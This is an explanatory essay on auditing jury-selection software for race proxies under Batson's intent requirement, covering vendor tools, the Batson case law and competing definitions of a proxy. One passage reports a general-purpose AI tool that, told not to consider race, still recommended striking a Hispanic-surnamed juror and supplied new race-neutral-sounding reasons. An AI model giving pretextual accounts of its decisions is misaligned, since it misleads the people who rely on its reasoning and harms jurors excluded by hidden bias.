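# Auditing opaque models for race proxies under laws that require discriminatory intent

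## Jury strikes and software that ranks jurors

Much of American anti-discrimination law forbids people to act because of race, sex or another protected trait. Such rules depend on purpose, which makes them hard to apply to statistical models. A model that never receives anyone's race can still sort people by features that correlate with race, even if neither its makers nor its users intended it. Models are often opaque, meaning that nobody outside the company that built them can tell why they produce their outputs, because they are secret, too complex, or both. Auditors try to learn about such a model by examining its inputs, its outputs and what the outputs depend on.

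Jury selection is a clear example of the difficulty. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the US Supreme Court barred prosecutors from removing jurors because of their race. Lawyers can now buy software that scores prospective jurors and ranks them from best to worst.

### How lawyers pick a jury

A court summons more people than it needs. The group that reports for a particular trial is the panel, or venire. The judge, the lawyers or both then question the panel in a stage called voir dire, often after its members have filled in a written questionnaire. If an answer shows that someone could not judge the case fairly, the judge removes that person "for cause". The law sets no limit on removals for cause, but each one needs a reason that the judge accepts.

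Each side may use a set number of peremptory strikes to remove jurors without giving a reason, unless the other side challenges a strike as discriminatory. The court has already found these jurors "indifferent", meaning impartial in that case, as a speaker explains on the *Jury Duty Show*, which the state of Massachusetts publishes. Each party ordinarily gets three strikes in a federal civil trial, and felony trials allow more. Arizona became the first state to abolish peremptory strikes, a change that the law article *Facile Racial Justice* examines.

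Lawyers often know very little about potential jurors, so they rely on stereotypes. VICE's 2020 article *This Company Is Using Racially-Biased Algorithms to Select Jurors* describes lawyers who receive several hundred names one day before selection begins. Larry Eger, an elected public defender in Florida, told VICE that as a young man he favoured young women, but later found that he did better with grandmothers. He also guessed that most defence lawyers expect a Black juror to be more sympathetic to their side. Prosecutors long acted on the same assumption, and courts let them use peremptory strikes to keep Black people off juries through most of the twentieth century, according to the Equal Justice Initiative, a legal non-profit.

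### What *Batson* forbids

Under *Batson*, a lawyer may not strike a juror because of the juror's race, since doing so violates the juror's right to equal protection under the Fourteenth Amendment. The Supreme Court extended the rule to sex in *J.E.B. v. Alabama* (1994), and it applies in both civil and criminal trials. When one side objects to a strike, the judge applies a three-step test that ends with deciding what the striking lawyer's purpose was. *Steve Herman Examines ABA's Formal Opinion on Discrimination in Jury Selection* lists age, marital status and socioeconomic condition among the grounds that courts have allowed, though many people would think them unfair. The justices still disagree about particular cases, and in 2026 they split 5–4 over jury discrimination in Mississippi, as The Charlotte Post reported in *Supreme Court ruling a win for colorblind jury selection* (2026).

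A protected attribute is a trait, such as race or sex, that the law forbids people to base a decision on. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. In constitutional cases like *Batson*, courts use the term purposeful discrimination, which means acting because of the attribute. Merely knowing that a choice will burden one group more than others is not enough. Disparate impact occurs when a rule or practice that is neutral on its face burdens one protected group more than others, whatever its purpose.

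*Batson* prohibits only disparate treatment. Suppose a lawyer strikes every juror below a certain income, and most of those jurors are Black. The strikes are lawful under *Batson* if income was the actual reason, but not if it was a pretext for race. Large racial gaps in strike rates can therefore persist without any one strike being provably illegal. VICE cites a study of the post-*Batson* trials of 173 people on North Carolina's death row, in which Black jurors were two and a half times as likely to be struck as other jurors. That figure is troubling, but it does not show which lawyers acted on race and which struck jurors for reasons that correlate with it.

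### What the software takes in and puts out

In a 2026 guide, InfoTrack, which sells court-filing software, sorts the tools on the market into those that research jurors, those that score them and those that simulate a whole jury.

Juror research tools collect publicly available information about people. According to Magna Legal Services' *JuryScout* page, a report can cover a juror's social media accounts, address, voter registration, criminal record, relatives and neighbours, hunting permits and census data. The product also profiles jurors by habits such as how often they post and whether they use an alias. Vijilent's Reveal uses similar material.

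Scoring tools rate individual jurors. Jury-X, which works for plaintiffs, places a staff member in the courtroom while the lawyers question jurors. Its software evaluates their answers as they give them, assigns each juror a bias score and produces a ranked list of whom to strike, according to Legaltech Hub's *Jury-X* entry.

Simulators mostly rate the case. Legaltech Hub's *Jury Analyst* entry describes virtual panels that imitate the demographics and attitudes of real ones. Courtroom, a new company, offers large law firms simulated reactions from jurors and judges and claims more than 90% accuracy, as Pulse 2.0's *Courtroom Emerges From Stealth With Pre-Seed Funding* reported in June 2026. However, the law firm Holland & Hart summarises a 2025 analysis in which Schweitzer and Salerno compared commercial AI mock jurors with people on two cases and found that the predictions differed widely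 from human decisions and from one another. Simulators matter least for *Batson*, because using them only to test arguments does not involve striking jurors.

Most known buyers of this software are civil lawyers, and there is less evidence that prosecutors buy it. Perkins Coie's *Talking Jury Selection With JurorSearch CEO Dan Johnson* (2022) lists prosecutors, civil litigators and jury consultants as people such software helps. But according to Stanford CodeX's *JurorSearch* entry, the platform stores questionnaires, notes and ratings and tracks strikes, which is quite different from predicting votes.

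### Momus, Voltaire and Vijilent

Momus Analytics, founded by the trial lawyer Alex Alvarez, makes the best-documented scoring tool. It uses public records and social media posts to score prospective jurors for "leadership", "social responsibility" and "personal responsibility", then ranks the panel by those scores. VICE asked lawyers, jury consultants and researchers to review the company's pending patent application, which listed race among the predictors. According to the company, people of Asian, Central American or South American descent were more likely to be leaders, and people who described their race as "other" were less likely. Working for the postal service or supporting the National Rifle Association also counted towards leadership, while boat captains and airplane pilots counted as non-leaders.

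Momus did not explain in the application what data it used to train its model. Leslie Ellis, then president of the American Society of Trial Consultants, told VICE that she would not rely on such traits and that easily counted characteristics like these more often stand in for something else.

Two competitors, Voltaire and Vijilent, presented themselves as more cautious. Both ran jurors' public writing through an IBM product that sorted people by five broad personality traits, and in 2020 both said they did not predict how a juror would judge a particular case. Voltaire's founder, Basit Mustafa, said that the company refused to search for keywords about race or sex and turned away cases likely to involve either, such as housing discrimination cases. Vijilent's founder had considered selling predictions but decided that demand did not justify the work, because a usable model would need data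 from more than a hundred jury outcomes.

This contrast was less clear than it looked. Three years earlier, *Software provides real-time predictions on how potential jurors might vote*, an article in the American Bar Association's magazine, ABA Journal, had described Voltaire as delivering such predictions. Voltaire had by then supplied information for 105 trials.

Momus has also changed its account. By 2023 the company said it did not use race, sex, religion, age or country of origin in its ratings, according to ABA Journal's *AI tools can help litigators pick jurors who might be on their side*. The patent application does not prove that statement false, because an applicant describes what it wants to protect and the product may differ. In a March press release, Momus Analytics (2026) still offered "jury selection software" that quantifies "risk factors", without listing them. InfoTrack's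 guide lists Momus and Vijilent as current products but omits Voltaire.

Companies that sell jury-ranking software may no longer use race as an open input. That practice was easier to audit, because a company that listed race as a predictor had already supplied much of the evidence. When a company says it has deleted race, an auditor has the harder task of working out whether the remaining inputs act as proxies for it.

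### A test against human consultants

Until recently, vendors' claims were most of the available evidence on whether juror-ranking software predicts verdicts. *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled test run in January 2026. The researchers recruited 410 mock jurors online, gave them a questionnaire about their background, experiences and attitudes, showed them a summary of a dispute over a firing, and asked for a verdict. They represented each juror with 29 features, trained their models on 273 jurors, and tested them on the other 137. Three professional jury consultants made predictions from the same questionnaires without seeing the verdicts, and their majority vote served as the human benchmark.

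The better model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each built on a random sample of the data. It classified 112 of the 137 held-out jurors correctly (81.8%), while the consultants classified 95 correctly (69.3%). The precision and recall in the paper imply that 78 of the 137 had taken one side, so always guessing that side would have been right 57% of the time. The forest's advantage over the consultants is real, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 20 percentage points.

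The test covers one civil case and uses online volunteers who never sat in a courtroom or deliberated. It also appears to have an interested party behind it. A 2023 ABA Journal article names Ashwin Murthy, an artificial intelligence engineer in California, as the founder of Jurypicks, a start-up that was building tools to find the most telling questions for prospective jurors. The article used a wrongful-termination case as its example. The 2026 paper's first author has the same name, field and state, and chose the same kind of case, so he is almost certainly the same man. The paper gives Amazon as his employer and declares no conflicts of interest. None of this makes the accuracy figures wrong, but someone with no commercial interest in the results should repeat the test.

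For an audit, the more important gap is that Murthy and colleagues did not test the models for fairness, such as by checking whether they erred more often for one racial group or would have led a lawyer to strike more of its members. They compared models with and without demographic features such as race and gender. Accuracy was 81.8% in both cases, which they took as a sign that the predictive signal came from attitudes.

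The predictive power did come from attitudes. The two strongest features were agreement that diversity initiatives unfairly advantage certain groups and agreement that employers should consider race in hiring. (The paper labels the second "demographic", although it is an opinion.) The third was the response on whether saying "I don't see color" indicates racial bias. The three carried about 42% of the forest's total feature importance, a measure of how much each feature helps the trees separate the two sides. Adding race to the model would gain nothing if answers to such questions differ by race, because the answers would already carry that information, and it would also gain nothing if they do not differ. Identical accuracy with and without race is therefore consistent with both cases, and only a test by group could distinguish them. Murthy and colleagues state that removing protected attributes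 is not enough to make a model fair or lawful.

### Why leaving race out does not remove it

A model can score jurors by race even after the race column is deleted, because addresses can stand in for it. Suppose a vendor trains a model on past jurors, and that 60% of the Black jurors and 40% of the white jurors leaned towards acquittal, regardless of where they lived. Neighbourhood A is 90% Black and neighbourhood B is 10% Black. The vendor deletes the race column but keeps the address. In A, the share leaning towards acquittal is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%. In B it is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 40% = 42%. A model that uses only the address will score every resident of A at 58 and every resident of B at 42, and the entire 16-point gap comes from race. White residents of A get the higher score too, so the pattern is hard to spot from any single strike.

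A proxy is a feature that stands in for a protected attribute, though scholars disagree about exactly which features count. Serra (2026), in *Stacking the Deck*, identifies postcodes, surnames and patterns of language as the proxies that matter in commercial jury tools. Telling a system to ignore race may work no better than deleting the race column from its data. InfoTrack describes Serra's test of a general-purpose AI tool that had flagged a juror's Hispanic surname. When she told the tool that it could not consider race, it still recommended striking the juror but gave new reasons that did not sound racial.

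In ABA Journal's *Professor says data mining can improve jury selection*, the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson said that lawyers choose jurors by race, gender and age partly because they know nothing else about them. With better information, they would rely less on stereotypes. (He later told VICE that an algorithm that weighs race amounts to "tech-washing" a racial assumption.) This argument for data mining is strongest when the added data bear directly on the case, as when a juror in a medical malpractice trial has several friends who are doctors, and weak when the added data are an address and a surname.

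### A running example

In a hypothetical case, a prosecutor uses a model that predicts which jurors lean towards acquittal. The model does not take race as an input. The panel has 40 jurors, 10 Black and 30 white. The model recommends eight strikes, and the prosecutor makes all eight.

| | Black jurors | White jurors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the panel | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Struck | 4 | 4 | 8 |
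| Left after the strikes | 6 | 26 | 32 |

Half of the strikes have fallen on a quarter of the panel. The defence objects under *Batson*.

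## What Batson requires a challenger to prove

When the defence objects to the eight strikes in the running example, the judge follows three steps to determine why the prosecutor made them. The defence first shows some sign that race played a part, the prosecutor then gives a race-neutral reason, and the judge decides whether that was the actual reason. The burden of persuasion stays with the defence throughout.

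The procedure dates from the Supreme Court's *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986). At James Batson's burglary trial, the prosecutor struck all four Black people on the venire. The judge allowed the strikes, remarking that the parties could "strike anybody they want to". *Swain v. Alabama* (1965) supported his ruling because it required a defendant to prove that the state had removed Black jurors in case after case. Swain lost although no Black person had served on a jury in his county for more than a decade. The Court dropped that requirement in *Batson*, so a defendant can now rely on the strikes at his own trial alone.

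### Step one: a first showing

The objecting party must make a prima facie case, which means pointing to facts that raise an inference that the other side struck jurors because of race. In *Johnson v. California* (2005), the Supreme Court held that California's standard was too strict because it required objectors to show that discrimination was more likely than not. *Batson* also required the defendant to share the race of the struck jurors, but the Court dropped that condition in *Powers v. Ohio* (1991).

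Challengers usually rely on a count of strikes, and no particular count is decisive. The Missouri Court of Appeals once thought that a prosecutor who had used a third of his strikes on Black jurors did not have to explain them. In the running example, the prosecutor struck 40% of the Black jurors and 13% of the white ones. A judge could infer discrimination from those figures, though they are much weaker evidence than in Batson, where the prosecutor struck all four Black jurors.

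If the lawyer who struck the juror volunteers reasons before the judge has ruled on the challenger's first showing, the judge can skip step one and go straight to the reasons.

### Step two: a reason that need not be good

The striking party now has the burden of production, so it must state a reason but need not prove anything. The Supreme Court set a very low standard for that reason in *Purkett v. Elem* (1995). A Missouri prosecutor said he had struck a Black man for his long, unkempt hair, moustache and goatee. A federal appeals court ruled that a reason with no bearing on jury service was not enough. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that step two "does not demand an explanation that is persuasive, or even plausible". A silly or superstitious reason is enough at step two if it is not itself racial, but the judge may disbelieve it at step three.

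Justice Stevens, dissenting with Justice Breyer, asked why a prosecutor could satisfy step two by saying that a juror's surname began with S, but not by saying he had a hunch. Stevens thought the prosecutor's reason should relate to the case at hand, as the Court had written in *Batson*.

A prosecutor's answer still fails if he merely denies a racial motive, vouches for his own good faith, or says he expected Black jurors to side with a Black defendant. The last answer fails even if it is statistically accurate. In the invented population where 60% of Black jurors and 40% of white jurors leaned towards acquittal, a prosecutor who gave those percentages as his reason for striking Black jurors would be admitting a violation.

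Step two is therefore very easy to pass, but by then the lawyer has put a reason on the record that an auditor can check.

### What "purpose" means

At step three, the judge decides whether the objecting party has proved purposeful discrimination. Under the Supreme Court's *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a case about government jobs, the decision-maker must have chosen a course of action at least in part "because of", and not merely "in spite of", its adverse effects on an identifiable group. Knowing that the choice would burden that group is not enough.

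Massachusetts gave veterans who passed a civil service exam priority over almost everyone else who passed. Helen Feeney, who was not a veteran, earned the second-highest score for a job with the Board of Dental Examiners in 1971. The state ranked her sixth, behind five male veterans, and a veteran with a lower score got the job. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, mainly because the United States had never drafted women, and partly because federal rules had limited how many could enlist.

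Veteran status was thus a near-perfect correlate of sex, but the Court upheld the law by seven votes to two. One reason was that the correlation was lopsided. By Justice Stevens's count, the preference disadvantaged 2,954,000 women but also 1,867,000 men. Almost all veterans were men, but so were 39% of non-veterans. The majority thought too many men had lost out for the law to be a pretext for preferring men.

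The other reason was the law's history. The legislature had first adopted this form of preference to help a small group of ageing Civil War veterans. It had always defined veterans in neutral terms, and in 1943 it extended the benefit to women who served in unofficial auxiliary units. The trial court had found that the state did not intend to disadvantage women, and Feeney had conceded the point.

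The *Feeney* majority accepted that when a rule's harm to one group is inevitable, a judge can draw "a strong inference" that the decision-maker wanted the harm. The historical evidence about the Massachusetts law defeated that inference. The majority also wrote that if no neutral ground could plausibly explain the law's impact, the impact itself would show that the state was really sorting by sex. A vendor whose juror model uses a feature that tracks race as closely as veteran status tracked sex may have no comparable history to offer, so *Feeney* does not guarantee that the feature would survive a challenge.

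Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Brennan, dissented. Among adults in Massachusetts, 47% of men were veterans, compared with 0.8% of women. Because the gap was so large and foreseeable, he would have made the state prove that sex had played no part. He argued that lawmakers often act for several reasons at once, so a wish to help veterans did not rule out a wish to keep women in their place. He added that until 1971 the law had exempted job requests "especially calling for women", which had steered women into low-grade clerical work. Under Marshall's view, a large measured gap would have been enough to shift the burden of proof, but under the majority's rule the burden stays with the challenger. A prosecutor who knows that a model's recommendations fall mainly on Black jurors, and follows them anyway, does not violate *Batson* on that ground alone. It is also hard to say whose purpose counts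 when software recommended the strike.

### The bilingual jurors in *Hernandez*

In *Hernandez v. New York* (1991) the Supreme Court applied this definition to a proxy in jury selection. Hernandez was on trial for a shooting, and the prosecution expected testimony in Spanish. The prosecutor struck four potential jurors whom the defence identified as Latino. Two had brothers with criminal convictions, and Hernandez dropped his objection to those strikes. The other two were bilingual, and the prosecutor said their answers and demeanour had made him doubt that they would accept the interpreter's version of the testimony.

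Hernandez argued that this amounted to striking people for being Latino, because speaking Spanish tracked ethnicity closely in New York and any honest bilingual person would hesitate if asked to ignore what a witness had actually said. Justice Kennedy, writing for four justices, ruled that the prosecutor's reason was neutral. It divided jurors into those who might resist the official translation and those who had given no cause for doubt, and he thought each group would include both Latinos and non-Latinos. Even if the criterion excluded a high proportion of bilingual jurors, it would remain neutral at step two unless the prosecutor had adopted it to exclude them. Justices O'Connor and Scalia agreed with the result but thought Kennedy had written more than the case required.

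Kennedy then gave disparate impact a role at step three, where a judge may treat it as evidence of pretext. He acknowledged that striking jurors over their ability to speak Spanish, in a community with many Latino residents, raised a plausible inference of discrimination. He suggested that a judge could test the prosecutor's sincerity by offering to let bilingual jurors discreetly raise concerns about the translation during the trial, and could count it against the prosecutor if he still wanted to strike them. An auditor can adapt this test by looking for a neutral alternative that would have met the lawyer's stated concern while removing fewer jurors of one race.

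None of this helped Hernandez, because the trial judge had believed the prosecutor. Appeal courts defer heavily to such findings, which depend on whether the judge thought the lawyer was telling the truth.

Kennedy wrote that the case would have been quite different if the prosecutor had simply said that he did not want Spanish speakers. For some ethnic groups in some communities, he added, a court might have to treat language as "a surrogate for race". He did not say how closely a feature must track race before a court must treat it this way.

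### Evidence that a reason is a pretext

The Supreme Court held in *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005) that at step three the judge must consider all the evidence that bears on the lawyer's motive. Race need not be the only motive. The Court overturned Curtis Flowers's Mississippi murder conviction because the trial judge had clearly erred in finding that one strike was not "motivated in substantial part by discriminatory intent", according to SCOTUSblog's *Flowers v. Mississippi*.

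Strike rates are usually the first evidence available. In *Miller-El*, Texas prosecutors struck 10 of the 11 Black panel members still eligible. Such rates suggest a racial motive, but they do not show whether the reason given for striking a particular juror was the real one.

Comparative juror analysis tests a lawyer's stated reason for a strike by checking whether the lawyer kept jurors of another race whom the reason also fit. In *Snyder v. Louisiana* (2008), the prosecutor said he had struck a Black student teacher partly because a long trial would clash with his teaching duties. But the prosecutor had accepted white jurors whose outside commitments were at least as pressing, and the Court found the explanation was a pretext.

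Unequal questioning can show that a lawyer is looking for an excuse to strike a juror. At Flowers's sixth trial, the state asked a total of 145 questions to the five Black jurors it struck and 12 questions to the 11 white jurors who sat on the jury. ABA Journal's *Kavanaugh opinion overturns conviction of black defendant for racial bias* reported that Justice Kavanaugh concluded the prosecutor was apparently trying to find pretexts.

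In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), a death penalty case from Georgia, the state's main reasons for striking one Black juror, Hood, changed over time. The Court took this as a sign of pretext, according to a summary by the UNC School of Government (2016). The prosecution's own notes were more damning. Justice Alito later listed them in an opinion that FindLaw reproduces. Someone had circled the race of Black jurors on their questionnaires and labelled three of them "B#1", "B#2" and "B#3". A list headed "definite NO's" included every Black prospective juror. Foster obtained this file almost twenty years after his trial, and few defendants ever see anything like it.

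A prosecutor's history can also count, and there was an unusual amount of it in Flowers's case because the same prosecutor tried him six times. In *Flowers v. Mississippi*, the Supreme Court (2019) reviewed the record of each trial. The state used its strikes against all five Black prospective jurors at each of the first two trials, all 15 of its strikes against Black jurors at the third, and all 11 at the fourth. There is no record of the race of the prospective jurors at the fifth. At the sixth, the state struck five of the six Black prospective jurors. A trial judge stopped the prosecutor only once, at the second trial, when he said that a Black juror had been nodding off. The judge found this false and seated the juror.

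The Court drew this history from Flowers's own trials. Filip (2024), in *The Batson Challenge*, describes a much larger body of evidence that journalists had compiled from 225 trials over 26 years, during which the prosecutor's office struck 50% of eligible Black jurors and 11% of eligible white ones. The Court did not rest its decision on those data. Filip regards this as a missed chance to settle whether a prosecutor's career record can help prove discrimination against one juror. An auditor who can show how a model behaved across hundreds of panels faces the same uncertainty.

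### *Pitchford v. Cain* and the order of argument

The Supreme Court split 5–4 over jury discrimination in *Pitchford v. Cain*, decided on 28 May 2026. In 2004 Terry Pitchford and another teenager robbed a grocery store, and the other teenager shot the owner dead. Mississippi charged Pitchford with capital murder. The prosecutor struck four of the five Black potential jurors. He said one had returned to court 15 minutes late, two had brothers convicted of violent offences, and the fourth was, like Pitchford, young, unmarried and a father.

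The judge declared each reason race-neutral and moved on to the defence's strikes. He never decided whether the stated reasons were the prosecutor's actual ones. The defence raised the subject again at the end of jury selection, and according to the majority, the judge cut them off twice. A jury of 11 white people and one Black person convicted Pitchford and sentenced him to death. Denning notes in *Case Summary* that the prosecutor and trial judge were the same as in *Flowers*.

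Mississippi's highest court held that Pitchford had given up his claim by not arguing pretext at trial. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, called that conclusion unreasonable. The trial judge had skipped step three, and once a prosecutor has given his reasons, an objection to the strikes is an argument that the reasons are pretextual. Kavanaugh added in a footnote that defence lawyers typically try to show that the prosecutor kept similarly situated white jurors, because this "is often the only way" to prove a violation at step three.

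Justice Gorsuch, writing for the four dissenters, accepted that defendants commonly use both statistical and comparative arguments, but he thought Pitchford's lawyers had made only the statistical one during jury selection. They had pointed out that the prosecutor struck four of five Black jurors, leaving one, in a county that was about 40% Black. They had not asked the judge to compare any struck Black juror with a white juror. The comparative argument first appeared in one sentence of a post-trial motion. Gorsuch thought Mississippi was entitled to hold that making one argument did not preserve the other.

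The majority did not decide whether the prosecutor had discriminated, and sent the case back for further proceedings. The case had reached the justices under the federal habeas statute, which lets federal courts overturn state convictions only in narrow circumstances. The lesson for challengers is to present both the count and the juror-by-juror comparison before jury selection ends, because correcting a mistake later can take decades. Clarke (2025), in *Eleventh Circuit Overturns 1990 Alabama Death Sentence Over Racially Biased Jury Selection*, reports a successful *Batson* claim that took some 35 years.

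### Whom the rule binds

*Batson* concerned prosecutors. The Supreme Court extended the rule to civil litigants in *Edmonson v. Leesville Concrete* (1991) and to criminal defendants in *Georgia v. McCollum* (1992). Although private lawyers do not work for the state, the justices held that the Constitution applies to their strikes because they exercise them in a public court with a judge's help. The rule therefore covers civil lawyers who buy juror-ranking software.

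The Batson rule covers race, ethnicity and sex. The Supreme Court has not extended it to religion or sexual orientation, and lower courts have disagreed about both.

The rule protects each juror individually, so a lawyer cannot cure a racial strike by balancing the totals. Suppose the prosecutor in the running example worries about appearances, spares two of the four Black jurors he would have struck, and strikes two more white jurors because they are white. He has now struck two of 10 Black jurors and six of 30 white jurors, 20% of each group, but he has violated *Batson* twice. A vendor that equalised its strike recommendations by taking each juror's race into account would invite the same objection.

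For an auditor, the three steps lead to different questions.

| Step | What the judge decides | Who has the burden | Questions for an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: first showing | Do the facts raise an inference that the party struck jurors because of a protected attribute? | The challenger, who need not show that discrimination is more likely than not | How many jurors of each group were eligible, and how many did the party strike? |
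| Two: neutral reason | Has the party stated a reason other than the protected attribute? | The striking party, which must state a reason but need not prove it | What reason did the lawyer give for each juror, and in what words? |
| Three: finding on pretext | Did discriminatory intent motivate the strike in substantial part? | The challenger, who must persuade the judge | Did the lawyer keep jurors of another race who fit the reason? Did the lawyer question them differently? Has the reason changed? What do the lawyer's notes and past strikes show? |

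## What makes a feature a proxy for race

Before testing the prosecutor's model for race proxies, an auditor has to decide what counts as one. Correlation with race is too broad a test, because income, education, neighbourhood and views about the police all correlate with race to some degree. Scholars have proposed narrower definitions, but these disagree, so a feature can be a proxy under one and an ordinary predictor under another.

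The law professor Deborah Hellman (2025), in *Why the Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, sorts definitions of a proxy into three families. She writes S for the protected attribute, P for the feature that may be a proxy, and T for the target, which is what the decision-maker wants to predict. In the running example, S is race, T is a juror's leaning towards acquittal, and P could be any input to the model, such as postcode. Statistical definitions depend on how P, S and T correlate. Historical definitions depend on whether past discrimination explains the link between them. Intentional definitions depend on why someone chose P.

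### Statistical definitions

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, define proxy discrimination as disparate impact in which the unequal impact is part of what makes the feature useful to the decision-maker. To check this, a statistician adds race to the model. If the feature then stops predicting the outcome, it had been acting as a proxy for race.

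Their example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to genetic tests for BRCA variants. These variants strongly predict certain cancers, and the group's members are relatively likely to have a family history of those cancers. If the insurer added genetic risk to the model, membership would probably stop predicting claims, so membership is a proxy for genetic information. If the insurer added race instead, membership would predict claims about as well as before, so it is not a proxy for race, even if the higher prices fall mostly on African Americans.

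The same check works for jurors. Residents of an invented neighbourhood A (90% Black) are 16 points more likely to lean towards acquittal than residents of an invented neighbourhood B (10% Black). Residents of the same race are equally likely to do so in both neighbourhoods, so the postcode predicts votes only through race.

Now suppose that living in A has an effect of its own, perhaps because the police stop people there more often. In A, 65% of Black residents and 45% of white residents lean towards acquittal, compared with 55% and 35% in B. The gap between A and B is now 63 − 37 = 26 points across all residents and 10 points among residents of the same race. Race accounts for 16 of the 26 points and the neighbourhood for the other 10.

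Having a convicted relative might predict how a juror leans without standing in for race. Suppose that 70% of jurors with a convicted relative lean towards acquittal, against 40% of other jurors, whatever their race. Adding race to the model would not change its predictions. If 40% of Black jurors and 20% of white jurors have a convicted relative, Black jurors will still have a higher average acquittal score, at 52 against 46. Prince and Schwarcz would call that ordinary disparate impact.

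| Feature | Gap in lean towards acquittal, all jurors | Gap among jurors of the same race |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode, if the neighbourhood has no effect of its own | 16 points | 0 points |
| Postcode, if the neighbourhood has its own effect | 26 points | 10 points |
| Convicted relative | 30 points | 30 points |

A postcode is hard to classify when it has some predictive effect of its own, apart from its correlation with race. Hellman reads Prince and Schwarcz as saying that a feature is a proxy when it predicts the target *only* because it correlates with a protected trait. On that reading, a postcode that keeps 10 of its 26 points after race is accounted for is not a proxy. But Prince and Schwarcz wrote that the feature's usefulness must derive "at least in part" from its disparate impact, and by that definition the postcode is a proxy.

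Hellman's main objection to the definition is a case she calls Unintentional Redlining. In redlining, lenders and insurers refused to serve mostly Black neighbourhoods to get round laws against racial discrimination. The bank in Hellman's case has no such intent. Its model has no data on race, but it uses postcodes to predict who will repay a loan, and it disproportionately turns away Black and Latino applicants. Postcodes also track wealth and income, so they would still predict repayment if the bank added race to the model. Under the "only" reading, the bank is therefore not using a proxy for race, which seems wrong to Hellman.

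The "at least in part" wording largely avoids this objection, but under it nearly all features that correlate with race count as proxies to some degree, because most of them will lose a little predictive power once race is added to the model. An auditor would then need a threshold, which the definition does not supply.

Prince and Schwarcz think proxies are virtually inevitable when a forbidden attribute carries predictive information that the model cannot get more directly from other data. Deleting the obvious proxies then pushes the model towards less obvious ones, such as television habits or location data. The risk is lowest when the attribute predicts the outcome only because it is correlated with something that the model could use directly. A juror model that has little more than names and addresses is therefore at much greater risk of relying on proxies for race than one that has good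 answers about the courts, the police and the issues in the case.

### Historical definitions

Hellman once proposed that a feature is a proxy for a protected trait when the two correlate because of a history of discrimination or injustice. She has since criticised that account, but the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson defends a similar one in *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2025). Johnson holds that a feature is a proxy when it picks out the people it does because of a causal chain that began with discrimination against the protected group.

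Johnson's definition does not require a feature to correlate with race today. If banks once redlined a neighbourhood whose residents now have the same racial mix as the rest of the county, its postcode would not correlate with race. Under this definition, the postcode could still be a proxy if the old discrimination explains who lives there now. An audit that relied on correlations would miss it.

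Historical definitions handle Unintentional Redlining well, because discrimination helped create the link between postcode and race. They do badly on Facebook Group, Hellman's simplified version of the insurance case, in which the group supports people with a particular genetic disease. These people would seek one another out even in a society that had never mistreated them, so under historical definitions membership is not a proxy for the disease, though most readers will think it obviously is.

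On the historical view, a juror's postcode is a proxy for race because segregation shaped where people live. Having a convicted relative is a proxy to the extent that discriminatory policing and sentencing explain why more Black families include someone with a conviction. Distrust of the police qualifies on similar grounds, which is awkward because that attitude is highly relevant in a trial that rests on an officer's testimony. Both sides would want to know about it even in an all-white county. A defender of the historical view could answer that this relevance is itself the problem, because if the police gave Black residents good reason to distrust them, removing jurors for that distrust makes the original wrong worse. That is a serious moral argument, but it has little to do with what the lawyer intended in striking the juror.

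### Intentional definitions

Under an intentional definition, a feature P is a proxy for a protected attribute S only if someone chose P in order to select on S. Hellman finds this view in American constitutional law, especially in the "because of" test from *Feeney*. The original redlining meets this definition, but the Facebook Group and Unintentional Redlining examples do not, because neither the insurer nor the bank was trying to select on S.

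The Supreme Court used the word "proxy" in this sense in *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), which Prince and Schwarcz discuss. An employer had fired a worker whose pension was about to vest. The Court held that years of service are distinct from age, although the two correlate. It added that pension status could be a proxy for age if the employer assumed the two were correlated and acted on that assumption.

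Hellman points out that if a feature is a proxy for race only when it is used because it correlates with race, machine learning has almost no proxies, because a program has no reasons of its own. An auditor who sees only the model cannot apply this definition. Postcode would be a proxy in the model of a vendor that deleted race, saw accuracy fall, and added postcodes to recover the lost signal. It would not be a proxy in an identical model from a vendor that loaded every column it could find in the public records.

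The table applies each definition to Hellman's two cases and to the juror features. The verdicts on the insurer and the bank are hers, except in the "at least in part" column.

| Feature, and what it may stand in for | Statistical, "only" | Statistical, "at least in part" | Historical | Intentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook support group, for genetic risk | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Borrower's postcode, for race | No | Yes, if adding race weakens it | Yes | No |
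| Juror's postcode, for race | Only if it predicts nothing among jurors of the same race | Yes, if adding race weakens it | Yes | Only if someone chose it to select on race |
| Juror's convicted relative, for race | Probably not | Yes, if adding race weakens it | Yes, as far as discrimination explains the gap in convictions | Only if someone chose it to select on race |
| Juror's distrust of the police, for race | Probably not | Yes, if adding race weakens it | Yes, as far as discrimination explains the distrust | Only if someone chose it to select on race |

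### Capacity and use

Computer scientists often distinguish proxy capacity from proxy use. Proxy capacity is how well someone could recover the protected attribute from a feature or set of features. Proxy use occurs when the model's output depends on that information. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) takes this distinction from the computer scientist Michael Carl Tschantz, whose 2022 survey fitted different writers' definitions of proxy discrimination into one framework.

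The capacity to infer race from a model's inputs is common and proves little by itself. Weerts and colleagues give the example of face photographs. A program could probably work out skin colour from them, but that does not mean every face-recognition system trained on them uses skin colour to disadvantage a racial group. Similarly, a long juror questionnaire may let a statistician guess most jurors' race even if a model trained on it does not use the answers that reveal race.

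Checking inputs one at a time is also not enough. If a county's renters are mostly Black in the north and mostly white in the south, and its owners are the reverse, neither renting nor living in the north reveals anything about race on its own, but a model that combines the two can infer most residents' race. For this reason, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines proxy use by a program's intermediate computations, the partial results it produces before its output. A program uses a proxy if one of these partial results is strongly associated with the protected attribute and also influences the output. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) adapts this definition to linear regression, where a model adds up weighted features.

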